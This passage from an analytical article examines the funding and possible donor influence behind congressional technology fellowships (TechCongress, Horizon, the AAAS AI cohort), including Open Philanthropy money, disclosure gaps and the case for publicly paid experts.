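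David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about secrecy. He thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy or AI companies, and he called for full disclosure. He compared the arrangement to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a seemingly independent foundation.

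Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that it had taken no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, and that money was not its motive. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller rivals, though many AI experts disputed this. These replies are about financial gain and don't address Stretton's broader point, because Open Philanthropy wanted policy to address catastrophic risks from AI, which is a policy interest even if nobody profits from it.

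Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, said the fellowship had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their views on AI risk. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he added that Horizon turns down donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. But Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Mentioning the interest in catastrophic risks could attract like-minded applicants even without screening.

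The dispute continued in 2025, when the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* pointed to Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Horizon replied that host offices decide what fellows work on, and some of its fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. Influence is hard to prove in a case like this because, even if a funder's allies like a bill from an office with a fellow, the senator may have wanted it anyway.

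### How far the objection reaches TechCongress

Most of TechCongress's known money comes from foundations such as Knight, Ford, Hewlett and Packard, which don't sell AI, so Stretton's worry about financial gain mostly doesn't apply to them. His rule, read strictly, could still cover them, because foundations have policy aims too. Knight, for instance, announced its launch funding as a way to promote a free and accessible internet.

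The objection applies more directly to Horizon's grant. Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $240,000 to TechCongress, described only as a "Fellowship Grant". Horizon reported no grants in 2022, and the listing draws on returns up to 2023, so the payment dates from 2023. It was about 7% of TechCongress's income that year. The money could have paid for training Horizon's congressional fellows, for stipends or for something else.

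Much of the $240,000 probably came from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gives Horizon's 2022 contributions as $11,937,990. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists two grants that add up to exactly that amount, $11,837,990 from Good Ventures and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Grantable dates the larger grant to 2023, but Horizon's contributions that year were only $3.9 million, so Horizon evidently counted the grant in 2022. Grantable also lists $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for 2022, but that doesn't fit into the year's total and may be some of the same money counted twice. Horizon thus seems to have started 2023 with $11.7 million, almost all of it from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

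This indirect link predates the AI Safety Fellowship and doesn't show who paid for it. But it weakens Levine and Zwetsloot's comparison of Horizon with TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), because Horizon gave money to both groups that same year.

Skaggs's demand for disclosure applies more directly to TechCongress. A congressional office that hosts a fellow can't learn from TechCongress's public pages that Horizon was a donor, or whose money came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

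### Four questions for any programme

The AAAS cohort is a useful comparison because companies with a stake in AI law openly helped pay for it. In 2023 AAAS placed six AI specialists in Senate offices, including those of Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, two of the senators leading work on AI legislation. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35% of the money, as Bordelon reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023), also for Politico.

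| Question | TechCongress | AAAS AI cohort, 2023 | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the money? | Mainly foundations, as far as donors are known | Five AI companies (about 35%), foundations, nonprofits and individuals | Good Ventures at first, then mostly donor-advised funds in 2024 |
| Who selects the fellows? | TechCongress, with an independent board for the AI Safety Fellowship | AAAS | Horizon |
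| Who chooses the office? | Fellows and offices in Congress; for agencies, settled when TechCongress made the offer | AAAS says the companies had no say | Fellows and hosts |
| What does it disclose? | Its rules, but no full donor list | The companies' names and combined share, given to Politico | Some donors, but not the people behind the largest 2024 gifts |

Travis Moore, TechCongress's founder, told Politico in December 2023 that the organization had taken no corporate money in its two years as an independent nonprofit. In June 2026, its site still stated a policy against taking corporate money, and its published donors include no companies. The donor list is consistent with the policy but can't confirm that TechCongress followed it, because most of its income from 2021 to 2024 has no named donor. Companies, like individuals, can give through funds at a community foundation.

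TechCongress says its funders have no influence over selection, training or placement. For the AI Safety Fellowship, it promised an independent selection board and a process that removed applicants' names. In its current congressional process, only the first review is anonymous, and two interviews and reference checks follow. Removing names guards against bias towards particular applicants, which is its stated purpose, but it offers little protection against a donor who wants a certain kind of expert, since that donor would care about the selection criteria. An independent board is a better safeguard, but the fellowship announcement didn't name the board's members.

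AAAS and the companies likewise said that the companies had no part in choosing or placing fellows. But Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had proposed the cohort to AAAS in July 2023 and asked friends at the companies for money. Within a few weeks, AAAS had added the six fellows. None of the five companies funded the broader AAAS fellowship that year. Even if the companies never saw an application, their funding gave them some influence over whether and when Congress got extra AI fellows, which the usual safeguards on selection would not prevent.

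TechCongress's congressional fellows largely find their own offices, which limits what a donor could arrange. The AI Safety Fellowship gave its fellows less choice, because TechCongress planned to decide each fellow's agency when it made the offer, based on the applicant's skills and experience. Horizon's method is closer to the congressional one. Its fellows decide which hosts to pursue, with introductions from Horizon, and the host then directs their work, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Fellows may still cluster in the offices that matter most to a donor, because those offices do the most work on AI.

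The AAAS cohort does better on disclosure than its corporate funding might suggest, since AAAS gave Politico the companies' names and their share of the funding. Horizon's funding has become harder to trace because two managers of donor-advised funds, National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, provided $10.9 million in 2024, or 83% of its revenue. fundsforNGOs, a site for nonprofits, reports that Horizon says it takes no corporate money, but outsiders can't fully check this, as with TechCongress.

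Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation labelled its two technology fellows "presented by" Google and Facebook, so anyone could see who was paying. Zach Graves, who runs the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, still called the arrangement almost certainly unethical.

TechCongress also makes fellows sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest. TechCongress's *AI Security Fellowship* shows that the AI fellows had to sign one too. The statement covers board seats, consultancies and other paid or unpaid work, including future work, as well as the interests of a partner or dependents. It doesn't mention TechCongress's donors. Future work matters because about a third of TechCongress's congressional fellows go back to industry, in more policy-oriented roles. A fellow who hopes for such a job could have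 a reason to please a company that never donated to TechCongress.

### The AI Safety Fellowship as an exception

In the December 2023 article, Moore also said that TechCongress avoids fellowships built around a single technology. He called it "a red flag" when applicants wanted to work only on crypto or only on AI. A few months later, TechCongress announced a fellowship only for AI.

TechCongress meant it as a one-time demonstration for agencies, and said it was urgent because new AI models were arriving quickly and the government needed reliable ways to evaluate them. TechCongress had already decided to recruit only one congressional class in 2024 instead of two, partly because of the "critical moment" created by the growth of AI.

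These reasons make the exception understandable. An agency that has to test AI models needs specialists, whereas a congressional office usually needs someone who can also handle privacy or energy. But Moore's rule also gave some protection against donor influence. In a general programme, a donor who cares only about AI has to pay for fellows who may work on something else. In an AI programme, all of that donor's money goes to AI fellows, so it matters more who paid. It would also help to know whether TechCongress had the idea first or a donor offered the money first, but the public record doesn't show this.

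TechCongress has since shifted a little further towards specialists. For 2026 it sought experts in digital services, climate technology, criminal justice and space science. For 2027 it hoped for one or two fellows from climate and energy, government innovation, or science and research. AI isn't one of these specialties, and the specialists join the general congressional programme rather than a separate one.

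### The case for publicly paid experts

Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, thinks private money for fellows does some good but exposes a weakness. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026), he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". He told Politico in 2023 that fellows usually leave within a year or two, so Congress never builds lasting knowledge. A fellowship programme would have this problem even if its funding raised no concerns.

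Congress once had its own experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports in 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. It cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Graves estimates that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million, which is small by federal standards but about 35 times what TechCongress spent in 2024. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has taken on some of this work since 2019. Its technology team has grown from 49 people to more than 100, which Kosar calls "better than nothing".

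A new assessment office would not entirely replace fellows, because it would write studies for all of Congress, while each fellow helps one office with its bills and hearings. Congress would also need to pay for more technical staff in members' offices and committees. Kosar says few politicians will argue for this, because voters often assume Congress already has too many staff.

Defenders of fellowships reply that someone has to do the work in the meantime. Without independent experts, offices turn to companies. As a congressional aide, Moore asked a big technology company about a cybersecurity bill, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". Graves calls the reliance on fellows "suboptimal" but considers programmes like TechCongress and the AAAS fellowship a valuable stopgap. Zwetsloot also says that fellowships alone are not a long-term solution. The Hewlett Foundation says TechCongress will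 have succeeded when Congress no longer needs it.

Free staff could make it easier for Congress to put off hiring its own. The record is mixed. The House took over the digital service that TechCongress had piloted, and the AI job that Irwin reported in Representative Moran's office is a small step towards in-house expertise. But Moore said in 2023 that two thirds of his fellows wanted to stay in Congress and just under a third could, and that tight staff budgets made the shortage worse.
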